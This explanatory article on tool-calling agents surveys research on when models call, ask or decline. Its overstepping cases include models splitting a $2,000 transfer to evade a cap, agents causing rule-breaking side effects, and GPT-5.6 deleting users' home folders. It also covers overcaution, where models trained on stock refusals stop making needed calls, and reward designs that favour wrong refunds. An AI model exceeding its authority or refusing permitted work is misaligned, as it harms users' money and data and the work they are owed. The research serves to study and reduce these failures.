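| Described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Required arithmetic first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claimed special authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Described as an emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

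In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited.

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools drives the violations, but their comparison is weaker than that suggests because it measures different things in the two conditions. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the researchers could only check its advice. They state in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but Mistral without tools gave rule-breaking advice on 18% of the prompts in two categories. On emergency requests, its violation rate was the same with and without tools.

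Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed one in only 41%, and they attribute the difference to blocking. But 41% of the 50 runs in which the tool allowed forbidden transfers is not a whole number of runs. The figure makes sense if it means 41 of all 100 runs with tools, half of which had blocking switched on. In that case, Llama completed a forbidden transfer in 82% of the runs that allowed one (41 of 50), and the gap only reflects how many runs the researchers chose to block.

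The choice of models also limits the result. Both models are old, and Llama 3.1 70B called tools freely in Soni's test too, so it may call whatever tool it has. Yu and colleagues say that their prompts were stress tests and that violations are rarer in routine use. The result still matters for anyone who tests agents, because a developer who had read only Llama's answers would have judged it safe. It never gave advice that broke the cap, but it tried to break the rules in up to 85% of cases once it had a transfer tool. Higher stakes may not make agents more careful. In AuthorizationBench, a test of whether agents stay within their authority, they overstep about as often when direct harm follows as when it doesn't.

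### What a score for task success leaves out

One likely reason is that common training methods do not distinguish between minor and serious errors. Suppose the shop's agent from earlier also has a tool that deletes customer records, and a customer asks for a refund. In one training attempt, the agent looks up the wrong order and then issues the right refund. In another, it deletes a different customer's record and then issues the right refund. A program that checks only whether the refund went through gives both attempts full marks. If each mistake had instead caused the refund to fail, both attempts would have scored zero, so the model would not learn in either case that the deletion was worse.

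Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. If two wrong calls take the same amount of probability away from the right answer, they add the same amount to the loss, regardless of what either call would have done.

If a model is trained on a score that gives one point for each correct decision, whether to call or not to call, the threshold rule implies that it does best by acting whenever *p* is above 50%. That is too cautious for a search, where the threshold is 5%, and too reckless for an email, where it is 80%. If the score ignores needless calls, *C* is zero, and the model does best by calling a tool whenever there is any chance it will help.

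*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured violations that a success score can miss. On 115 tasks, many of them deliberately ambiguous, GPT-5.4 reached the goal 95.7% of the time but caused side effects that counted as violations in 18.3% of the tasks. That is 110 tasks with successes and 21 with violations, so at least 16 had both. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the same calculation gives at least 25 such tasks. The tasks were selected, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

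The researchers then added an instruction to stop and ask before certain changes, such as those affecting anything outside the system. GPT-5.4's violation rate fell to 5.2%, but it reached the goal in only 79.1% of tasks. A developer who trained the model only to reach the goal would therefore have rewarded the version without the instruction, which had more than three times as many violations.

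## The view that better training examples will fix it

Some researchers think models call tools too readily because their training data contains thousands of examples of calling tools and hardly any of declining or asking. On this view, the remedy is to add the missing examples.

Ross and colleagues base this case on the public datasets then available, of which they found only one, from Glaive AI, that included requests with no suitable function or with missing information. Two other popular datasets, APIGen and Hermes, had neither. In a test of finished models, which chose among four written responses, Llama 3.1 70B picked a tool call for 80% of the requests that no tool could serve and 95% of those that left out a required value. Qwen 2.5 72B picked a call for only 37% of the requests that no tool could serve, but it picked the response admitting that it couldn't help for just 4% of them.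 It most often chose to ask for more information, which wouldn't have helped. Too few training examples of declining could explain both patterns, though the comparison doesn't show what either model saw in training.

A model that learns only from calls can minimize its loss by calling every time. Adding examples of declining removes that solution, but the training could still fail. If the model cannot tell a group of requests apart, its average loss on them is lowest when its probability of opening a call equals the share whose target answer contains one. If a tenth of the group are declines, the model will call a tool 90% of the time on every request in the group, including those it should decline. To do better, it has to find a feature that separates the two kinds of request. Ideally, it learns to check whether the tool can do what the user asked, but any easier feature that works equally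 well on the training data would lower the loss just as much.

### Removing the right function and hiding its name

*Hammer*, a 2024 project led by the phone maker OPPO, made two changes to the 60,000 examples that APIGen had produced. The first added 7,500 copies of existing examples, with the correct function deleted from the available options and an empty list as the target answer. These copies address the simplest failure, in which a model calls a function because its training included no case where none of them fit.

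The second change, function masking, is for models that choose a function by its name. During training, the researchers replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings, randomized the default values, and changed the target calls to match. Only the descriptions showed what each function did. If the shop's `issue_refund` were called `x7Qp` in training, the model would have to rely on the description to determine that the function pays money to a card, and might then avoid calling it to send a replacement kettle.

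Models rely on names. When the researchers masked the names in the Seal-Tools test, the accuracy of an earlier model, xLAM-1B, dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. Hammer's accuracy dropped much less. A model trained with more masking learned the training task more slowly but did better on a different test.

The evidence for the added declines is weaker. Hammer-7B scored 72.9% on BFCL's irrelevance items in September 2024, while xLAM-7B, trained on the original dataset, scored 79.8%. The two started from different base models, so this doesn't show that the extra examples failed. A better-controlled experiment varied the share of declines among 10,000 training examples for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. More declines improved irrelevance detection but made the model worse at calling functions. About 10% declines gave the best overall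 balance, though the researchers expected this to vary with the model and the data.

Deleting the correct function also limits what the model can learn. The remaining functions may have little to do with the request, so the mismatch is easy to spot. Training the model to answer with an empty list also teaches it to stay silent, when it should often ask a question or explain what it can't do.

### Turning one request into three

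*When2Call* covers these other responses. Ross and colleagues built its training set from APIGen's requests and its test set from BFCL's contributed ones, using another language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to write the new text. The procedure has three steps:

1. Mixtral sorts the original requests by what answering them would take, such as public knowledge, a calculator, live information or a database. The researchers keep those that really need a tool.
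2. Each remaining request yields up to three versions. In the call version, the request and its correct call stay as they were. For the ask version, a program picks one of the function's required parameters, and Mixtral rewrites the request without that value. For the decline version, Mixtral reads the function's description and writes a new request that the function cannot serve.
3. Mixtral writes the other possible responses to each version, so that each comes with a direct answer, a tool call, a question and a decline.

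For the shop, the call version might be "Refund $30 on order 4417." The ask version would be "Refund $30", and the agent should ask which order the customer means. The decline version might be "Send me a replacement for the kettle in order 4417", and the agent should explain that it can't ship anything.

The ask and decline versions are hard because both stay close to the tool. An ask version is a proper request with one value missing. Decline versions are near misses because Mixtral is given the function when it writes them. Ross and colleagues say they asked Mixtral for a related request. The prompt they print doesn't include the word "related", but when they checked 50 decline versions, they found none that was completely unrelated to its tool. Nine of the 50 had other faults, such as vague wording or a question that the model could partly answer by itself.

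### Learning from a better and a worse answer

The researchers first used the data for supervised fine-tuning. They mixed it with ordinary tool data, using two examples of calling a tool for every example of asking a question or declining.

Their second method, reward-aware preference optimization, shows the model two responses to the same request, instead of only the correct one, and trains it to favor the better one. When a request needs a tool call, the worse response might be to decline, so the model also learns when not to decline. To preserve the model's ability to call tools, the researchers added an equal number of pairs that set a correct call against a damaged one, such as a call with a wrong value.

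Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. Let *y*₁ be the better response to a conversation *x* and *y*₂ the worse one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this stage. The quantity

*m* = *β* [log(π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*))]

measures how far training has moved the model towards the better response, where *β* controls how freely it may depart from the frozen copy. A separate reward *r* scores both responses, and the difference between the scores, multiplied by a constant *η*, gives a target:

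*M* = *η* [*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)].

Training brings *m* towards *M*. The original version of the method, which Ross and colleagues cite, converts both numbers into probabilities with σ(*a*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵃ) and minimizes

σ(*M*) log[σ(*M*) / σ(*m*)] + (1 − σ(*M*)) log[(1 − σ(*M*)) / (1 − σ(*m*))].

This loss is zero when *m* equals *M* and rises as *m* moves away from *M* in either direction. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a better-known method, is the special case in which *M* is infinite. Its loss, −log σ(*m*), keeps falling as *m* grows, so it always rewards a stronger preference. With a finite target, a slightly better response can count for less than a much better one.

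Suppose the frozen model is four times as likely to refund the kettle as to decline when the customer wants a replacement. Ross and colleagues got their best results with *β* at 0.05. With that value and a made-up target of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of declining by *e*^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, making the model almost twice as likely to decline as to issue the refund.

### What the added examples changed

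Ross and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B. The first two result columns come from BFCL. The others give the share of *When2Call* requests for which each version chose a tool call. That choice is correct in the third column and wrong in the last two.

| Training | Call accuracy (%) | Irrelevance detection (%) | Called when a call was right (%) | Called when a value was missing (%) | Called when no tool fitted (%) |
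|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool data | 62.2 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| With *When2Call* examples | 57.5 | 61.0 | 88.3 | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary data, then preference training | 62.5 | 78.1 | 76.6 | 24.4 | 8.2 |

On BFCL, preference training more than doubled irrelevance detection and left call accuracy unchanged, while supervised training on the new examples lowered call accuracy by almost five points. In the 4-billion-parameter version, however, both methods lowered call accuracy, from 57.9% to 51.7% with supervised training and to 54.0% with preference training.

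The *When2Call* columns look less favorable. After preference training, the 8B model failed to choose a call for 23.4% of the requests that needed one, up from 2.6%. BFCL's call accuracy may not reflect this because it also depends on the arguments. Half of the preference pairs trained the model to write better calls, so fewer wrong arguments could have offset more missed calls. However, the multiple-choice test, in which the model chooses between four prepared responses, may understate its ability. When the models wrote their own answers and GPT-4 Turbo sorted them into the four types, the preference-trained model's overall score (F1, which balances the two kinds of error for each type) was 66.1, compared with 52.4 in the multiple-choice test. The true rate of missed calls is probably lower than 23.4%, but I would not take the BFCL result as proof that the model learned restraint without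 missing more of the calls it should make.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the preference method, because that version had a different loss and different examples, including damaged calls that the supervised version never saw. In a better-controlled comparison, Kovalenko and Redchych continued training the same fine-tuned adapter (a small set of added weights) with several methods. On unfamiliar tasks, DPO and two methods that suppress bad answers did no better than further supervised training. Their wrong answers were of other kinds, such as repeated lookups, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ross and colleagues, but it suggests that the choice of examples may matter more than the loss.

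### Larger sets and longer conversations

Later training sets include the missing choices on a much larger scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 310,000 tool conversations, with an average of 4.4 tools each. Some require a clarifying question, and others have no suitable tool. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote the responses. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction-tuned version of that model chose a tool call for 83% of the *When2Call* requests that came with no tools. Unless someone filters them, responses from such a model could pass on the habit that the data is meant to correct.

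*TOUMAII* (2026) contains 4.5 million preference pairs, some of which target failures to call a tool when one is needed. In one pair, the user needs the weather in Tokyo and the harness provides a weather function. The worse response, from a small model, wrongly says that weather data are unavailable. Pairs like this could keep a model from learning that declining is always safe.

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on *When2Call*'s training set instead of training on fixed answers. They first rewarded the model for choosing the right behavior, which made it more confident in its mistakes. The share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. This is a serious problem for consequential actions, because an agent that is confident in its mistakes won't ask when it should.

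Their own method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the decision by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct response relative to a wrong one, so the reward depends on the model's confidence as well as its choice. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

| Training | *When2Call* accuracy (%) | Called a tool when none was offered (%) | Wrongly answered directly (%) | BFCL longer conversations (%) | BFCL irrelevance detection (%) |
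|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Reward for the decision | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 82.4 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 | 49.6 | 84.8 |

The simple reward nearly eliminated calls to missing tools, but the model made up more answers and its score on longer conversations fell by more than half. TRUST avoided most of that damage and slightly exceeded the 80.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. TRUST still called missing tools three times as often as the version with the simple reward, so a developer who cares most about those calls might not prefer it.

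Training on single requests can't teach a model what to do halfway through a task, so Zhou and colleagues trained a second model on whole conversations. They had a larger model label the correct choice at up to two important turns in each conversation. Adding these labels to the same training raised *When2Call* accuracy from 43.8% to 62.3% and the overall BFCL score from 38.2% to 44.5%.

Adding more examples has helped less with redundant calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 0.94 calls per task before training, 0.95 after supervised training on 900 examples and 1.00 after training on 6,000, though the researchers do not rule out that a stronger training method would work. One reason may be that whether a call is needed depends on what the model already knows, which the request doesn't show. Reinforcement learning that penalizes each call is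 an alternative way to reduce redundant calls.

### Training models to ask before destructive actions

None of the research datasets above deals mainly with authority, but OpenAI has described training for it. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's changes. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This exposes the model to a situation that a dataset of isolated requests leaves out.

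OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it trained GPT-5.6 to protect users' changes without those instructions. The largest version, Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 for avoiding overwrites and also completing the task correctly. In 39% of the tests, Sol protected the data but didn't complete the task correctly, so the score for avoiding overwrites is, on its own, a poor measure of how useful Sol's caution is.

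OpenAI also trains its models to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, which developers can change. This training is broader than examples about particular tools, because the model has to apply whatever rule its instructions contain. Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other confirmations. These scores are high, but if 0.98 means that Sol mishandled one transaction in 50, that would be too many for irreversible payments.

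A week after the system card appeared, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a different failure, in which GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when the model had full access to the computer and no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can change). The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's main folder, and then deleted the main folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports only "a handful" of cases and says OpenAI responded with clearer documentation, safer permission settings and additional safeguards.

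These deletions don't show that the training failed to achieve its purpose. A model can learn to respect a user's edits and still be wrong about which folder it is deleting, much as the PocketOS agent was wrong about which database its command would affect. To prevent that error, the examples would have to teach the model to check what a command will delete, even when it sees no reason to doubt its target.

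OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes broader changes to training for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, from pretraining, the first and largest stage, to more careful grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions. Because so much changed between the two models, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better examples. OpenAI calls such training "one layer of safety" and adds monitoring that can stop an agent.

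### Learning the cue instead of the principle

The main objection is that a model may learn the cue that marks the examples and miss the reason behind them. Kovalenko and Redchych report that examples transfer "along their cue rather than their label". Their model learned to decline when a tool was absent, but this did not teach it to decline off-topic requests. Examples of near-miss declines restored its irrelevance detection but made it less reliable at asking for confirmation.

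Their results also complicate the claim that training data has too few examples of declining to call a tool. A small model learned from the stock refusals in widely used public datasets not to call tools at all, and its accuracy on BFCL's expert-written items fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Removing these refusals brought accuracy back up to 84.8%. Ross and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they randomly paired tools with unrelated requests. The model got better at not calling tools when it shouldn't, but it also stopped making some calls it should have made.

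*When2Call* also contains a cue, because the only thing wrong with the requests in its ask examples is a missing value. If the tool suits the request and every value is present, the correct response is always to call. That rule works for a weather lookup, but the shop's agent would also follow it and delete a customer's record as soon as it had the customer's number. Nothing in the dataset teaches a model to wait for approval when it has everything it needs to act. Training on the dataset may even strengthen the habit Liu and colleagues found of treating a full set of values as a reason to call.

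Supporters reply that such failures show which examples are still missing, and that if the examples are varied enough, only the principle will work on all of them. Function masking follows this logic, since a random name can't serve as a cue. There is some evidence that the lessons carry over. TRUST reduced errors by 37% on *When2Call*, whose test and training requests came from the same procedure, and by 27% on BFCL's irrelevance items, which other people had written. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to requests from a different source, at least for the simple question of whether to call a tool.

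The reply is harder to accept for consequential actions. A developer can let an agent make needless searches, study them, and write the missing examples. With deletions and payments, the developer may discover the gap only after a user has lost something, as happened with GPT-5.6. Simulated users and files can reveal some of these failures earlier, if the developer thinks to simulate the right situation.

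## The view that models know when a tool is needed but are rewarded for calling anyway

Some researchers argue that models can already distinguish requests that need a tool from those that don't. In their view, a model that calls a calculator to add 20 and 20 has information indicating that it could do the sum alone, but neither its training nor its instructions encourage it to use that information. If they are right, more examples of declining to call a tool would be a poor remedy. They propose changing the reward, or reading the information out of the model and using it to steer the answer.

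### Easy tasks and the calls they attract

The main evidence comes from When2Tool, a benchmark that *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced in May 2026. Unlike the similarly named *When2Call*, it always offers a suitable tool, so the model only has to decide whether it needs it. Its 2,250 single-hop test tasks, which don't require a chain of dependent steps, cover 15 subjects such as arithmetic, historical dates and tracing code, with 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard tasks in each. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for the product of two enormous numbers or the year of a treaty that the researchers invented so that no model could know it.

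Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, almost two per task. Some of these were justified, because it solved only about 75% of the benchmark's easy tasks without tools. But that leaves roughly 190 tasks it couldn't solve alone, and it made nearly eight times that many calls. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on the same tasks, but most of these may have been needed, because it could solve only 37% of easy tasks without tools.

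Prompting a model to call tools less often can also make it skip calls it needs. When the system prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made fewer calls but became less accurate. The loss, measured as the change in accuracy divided by the number of calls saved per task, was 17 correct answers per 100 calls saved on easy tasks, 24 on medium ones and 42 on hard ones. A milder instruction, to use tools only if necessary, changed almost nothing.

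The pattern doesn't hold for every model. When Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to use tools sparingly, it made 22% fewer calls and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%. When it was asked to reason first about whether it needed a tool, it wrote that it intended to call one but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell to 47.9%.

Prompt wording can also raise the rate of unneeded calls. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 follow the system prompt more closely than earlier models, so forceful instructions written to fix missed calls may now cause unneeded ones. The guide recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", and says that telling Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt" makes it call the tool too often. This fits the view that the fault lies in what pushes the model to act, since rewording a prompt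 doesn't add to what the model knows. A prompt tuned for one model may also need retuning for the next.

### Reading the model before it answers

For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers at every layer, known as its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

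*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is the same function as in the preference-training loss. Because a probe can only weigh and add, it does little work of its own. If it succeeds, the hidden state must already contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

To train the probe, the researchers had each model answer 900 tasks without tools. They labeled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted the probe's weights so that *p* was high for the tasks the model had failed. The labels differ between models, since one model may give the right date where another doesn't.

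In use, if *p* is below a threshold, the harness starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite of what the sentence says. Raising the threshold suppresses more calls.

On the test tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The next table compares steering by the probe, at a threshold of 0.5, with three of the prompts. The figures are averages over the six models.

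| Method | Calls saved per task | Correct answers lost per 100 calls saved, easy tasks | Same, medium tasks | Same, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 0.06 | 3.5 | 17.9 | 44.4 |
| "Use sparingly" | 0.46 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| "Do not use any tools" | 0.71 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 60.4 |
| Probe | 0.48 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

The probe saved about as many calls as the instruction to use tools sparingly did, but lost far fewer correct answers. Overall, it removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It worked best on the smaller Qwen models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 0.94 calls per task to 0.58, while its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%.

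The Llama results are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost ten points of accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B gained five points and made a third fewer calls, but the number of calls hardly changed when the researchers moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Which of the two sentences began its reply had little effect. Starting the reply with any sentence about tools seems to have helped it more than the probe's predictions did. When the researchers forced it to follow the probe at the 0.5 threshold, its accuracy fell to 56.0%.

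Outside the benchmark, the researchers trained new probes for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six sets of search questions. On one set of two-step questions, searches fell by 56% and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On another set, of single factual questions, searches fell by only 6% and accuracy dropped by almost three points. These results use the best threshold for each set, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do a little worse.

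Customers of closed models can't read the hidden state because they don't have access to the model's internals. Anthropic has also stopped letting developers write the opening of a model's reply, starting with the Claude 4.6 models. Its own engineers could presumably still build a system that does both.

### Whether this amounts to knowing

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Many of the hard tasks contain visibly larger numbers or longer programs, and a classifier could separate them from easy tasks quite well using only these features. To check, the researchers trained a second probe just to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. It led to 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original probe at a similar number of calls. Labels based on what each model can do therefore help only slightly, and the researchers acknowledge that their probe may still rely partly on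 surface difficulty. Without retraining, the original probe's AUROC on the search questions was between 0.67 and 0.80, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to the benchmark.

Zeng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models misjudge what they know. They had models answer each math question 1,024 times without tools, then gave them a Python tool. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls on questions it had answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and it often made no calls on questions it had almost never got right.

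The two findings are compatible, because Zeng and colleagues observed only what the models did. A hidden state could contain a good estimate of the model's ability even if the model doesn't use it when deciding whether to call a tool. But their results do weaken the casual version of the claim, in which "knowing" means acting as if one knew, because these models don't act that way.

Zeng and colleagues also counted redundant calls on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each model, they classed a problem as simple if the model solved it without tools in at least half of eight attempts. The models called tools almost as often on simple problems as on difficult ones. The six leading models averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per difficult one. Other open models averaged 0.86 and 0.93, and models that had undergone reinforcement learning for tool use averaged 1.42 and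 1.57.

Access to the tool also lowered accuracy on the simple problems, from 93.2% to 86.4% for the leading models. Part of that drop may come from how Zeng and colleagues chose the simple problems. They based the choice on the no-tool attempts, so lucky successes raised the no-tool score but not the score with tools.

### Teaching a model what it can do alone

One of Zeng and colleagues' remedies uses direct preference optimization. Both responses in each training pair answer the same question correctly, but the preferred one makes at most about one call and the other makes many. After this training, one 32-billion-parameter model made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 3%. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, but its accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 math competition fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

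Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, had tried to teach the same lesson with written reasons. They defined a model's overuse rate as

*O* = *αβ*,

where *α* is the share of all questions that the model can answer correctly without tools, and *β* is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. A model that can answer 80% of questions alone and calls a tool on half of these has an overuse rate of 40%. The measure needs some care when comparing models. If a stronger model could answer 96% alone and had exactly the same habit, its overuse rate would be 48%, even though it was no less selective.

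Qian and colleagues built training questions that mix parts a model can handle alone with parts it can't. A question about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company, for example, requires the model to recall the company but search for the chip. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool, and justified each decision. The researchers then fine-tuned models on these annotated steps, teaching them to state why a step did or didn't need a tool before continuing.

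On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's overuse rate from 66.2% to 37.8% and Mistral 7B's from 30.3% to 15.8%. On harder math problems of the kind used in training, Llama's rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The approach helps, but Llama still makes needless calls on more than a third of grade-school problems, so it hasn't learned its own limits very well.

One of the three tools, alongside search and code, is asking the user, which matters for actions with consequences. Some questions can't be answered properly without it. Training made some models ask more often. Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model went from 1.8 to 3.3 calls on requests that left out the user's preferences, and it recovered far more of the missing details. A developer who judged the training only by the number of calls would have counted this as a failure.

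### Why an extra call costs the model nothing

Reinforcement learning for tool use often scores only the final answer. Suppose a call raises the chance of a correct answer from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Zeng and colleagues show that a model trained to maximize its reward should make the call only if

*p*₁ − *p*₀ > *λ*Δ / *R*,

where *R* is the reward for a correct answer, Δ is the extra cost of the call, and *λ* is the weight that the reward gives to cost. A score for the final answer alone sets *λ* to zero, so any improvement justifies a call. When the tool makes no difference, it has no reason to prefer either choice.

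Zeng and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers, and its tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training. But calls don't always increase when there is no penalty for them. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question about an image. Rewarding any call, whether or not it helped, led to many redundant calls.

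A habit of over-calling can grow when tool calls carry no penalty, and even a small bonus for calling can encourage it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that had used a tool. The model made more calls that fixed its mistakes, but also more that spoiled answers it would have got right.

### Charging for calls

Zeng and colleagues' second remedy is to deduct 0.05 for each call. In outline, an attempt with *n* calls scores

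1 − 0.05 × min(*n*, 16) if the final answer is correct, and −1 if it is wrong.

Suppose a question asks for the price of a $240 coat after a 15% discount. In one attempt, the model works out the answer, $204, without a tool. In another, it runs Python three times, once to calculate the price and twice to check it. If only the answer counts, both attempts score 1 and training doesn't favor either. With a penalty for tool calls, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 0.85, so training shifts probability towards the first.

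The penalty for each call is small enough that useful calls can still raise the model's expected score. A correct answer with 16 calls scores 0.20, while a wrong answer scores −1. If the model has an 80% chance of being right without a tool, one call is worth making as long as it raises that chance above about 82%.

After training with this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 calls across three math tests, down from 5.1, and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 calls to 1.1 with no overall loss of accuracy. In further runs in the same paper with different sampling settings, the smaller model still averaged at least 4.7 calls, so the result may depend heavily on details of the training.

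Other researchers have reported similar savings. Wang (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, combined correctness and efficiency in one reward and cut calls by up to 68.3% at comparable accuracy. The usual objection is that a uniform charge also discourages calls on hard questions, where the model needs them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, therefore made the charge depend on difficulty. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. The reward *r* for an attempt with *c* calls becomes

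[*d* + (1 − *d*) *e*^(−*β*(*c* − *c*₀))] × *r*,

where *d* is the share of attempts that failed, *c*₀ is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt, and *β* sets the strength of the charge. Take a correct attempt that made two calls more than it had to, with *β* at 0.5 for illustration. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeeded, it keeps 53% of its reward. If only two succeeded, it keeps 92%.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calls by 18% and improved its results by 7%. All of the reduction came from search questions, while calls on math rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99 per problem. The model still made about one call per GSM8K problem, although the same model without any of this training could solve 90% of them with no tool.

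*AdaTIR* (2026) also found that a penalty based on difficulty worked better than Wang's, cutting calls by 44.4% while raising accuracy on a math competition by 6.6 points. However, it allowed its own model one call per problem and compared it with models allowed three. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out another weakness in Wang's reward, which judges each attempt against the fewest calls in any correct attempt by the same model. That minimum shifts as the model changes, and if the model always makes a needless call, the minimum can include that call. Requiring the model to make some attempts without tools, as Chen and colleagues do, is one way to prevent this.

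### A needed call is not an allowed one

These methods all treat a call as wasteful if the model could have done without it. That is the right test for a redundant search, but it doesn't establish whether the user authorized an action. The probe is the clearest example, because its training label records whether the model fails without the tool, and no model can refund money or delete a file without one. If the shop's agent had such a probe, every refund request would get the label "tool needed". The probe would push the agent towards a refund even when a customer who had bought two pairs of headphones asked for money back on "the headphones" without saying which pair.

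A flat penalty per call has a related flaw. Suppose the grading program checks only that the right customer got her refund. In one attempt, the agent looks up three orders it didn't need and then issues the right refund, scoring 0.80 with four calls. In another, it refunds the wrong customer, notices, and then issues the right refund, scoring 0.90 with two calls. Training will favor the second attempt, even though it sent the shop's money to the wrong customer. An outcome-only reward would at least have scored the two attempts equally.

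The penalty on calls could also discourage the agent from asking the user questions. If a question counts as a call, as it does in SMART, an agent that guesses correctly without asking scores 0.05 more than one that checks first. Under the action threshold, the agent should ask whenever a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but the reward doesn't account for those consequences.

Newer rewards count calls in more refined ways, but they don't depend on what the calls do. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a call budget that grows with the task, so an agent can make six calls on a four-call task without penalty. It also gives full marks for making no call when none is needed. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) rewards the share of calls that run without an error. Under that reward, deleting the wrong database would earn full marks if the command ran, while an agent that rightly made no call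 would get nothing.

None of these rewards penalizes a call that makes a payment more than a call that runs a search, though others may. OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's conflicting edits in place comes closer because it concerns damage instead of the number of calls, but it covers only one kind of damage.

Penalizing all payments more heavily would also discourage the ones users want, so the penalty has to apply only to unwarranted payments. That requires a way to identify them during training. A redundant search can be identified by having the model answer without the tool, but for a payment, somebody has to specify what the user allowed in each training task. This is feasible in a simulation, where the developer writes the user's instructions, but the developer still has to think of the right situations in advance, which was also the problem with the previous view.

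In its guidance, Anthropic treats payments separately from the question of whether a tool is useful. It recommends a block of instructions telling Claude never to send a payment itself, even if a person says they have approved it, and instead to prepare a request for someone else to release. It says the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and also advises developers to have a person approve every call that can move money.

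## The view that permissions belong in software outside the model

Training with better examples and rewards makes a wrong call less likely, but not impossible. Supporters of external permissions think this isn't good enough for an agent that could delete a database. They want to set the agent's permissions in software that the model cannot alter, so that a forbidden call fails regardless of why the model made it.

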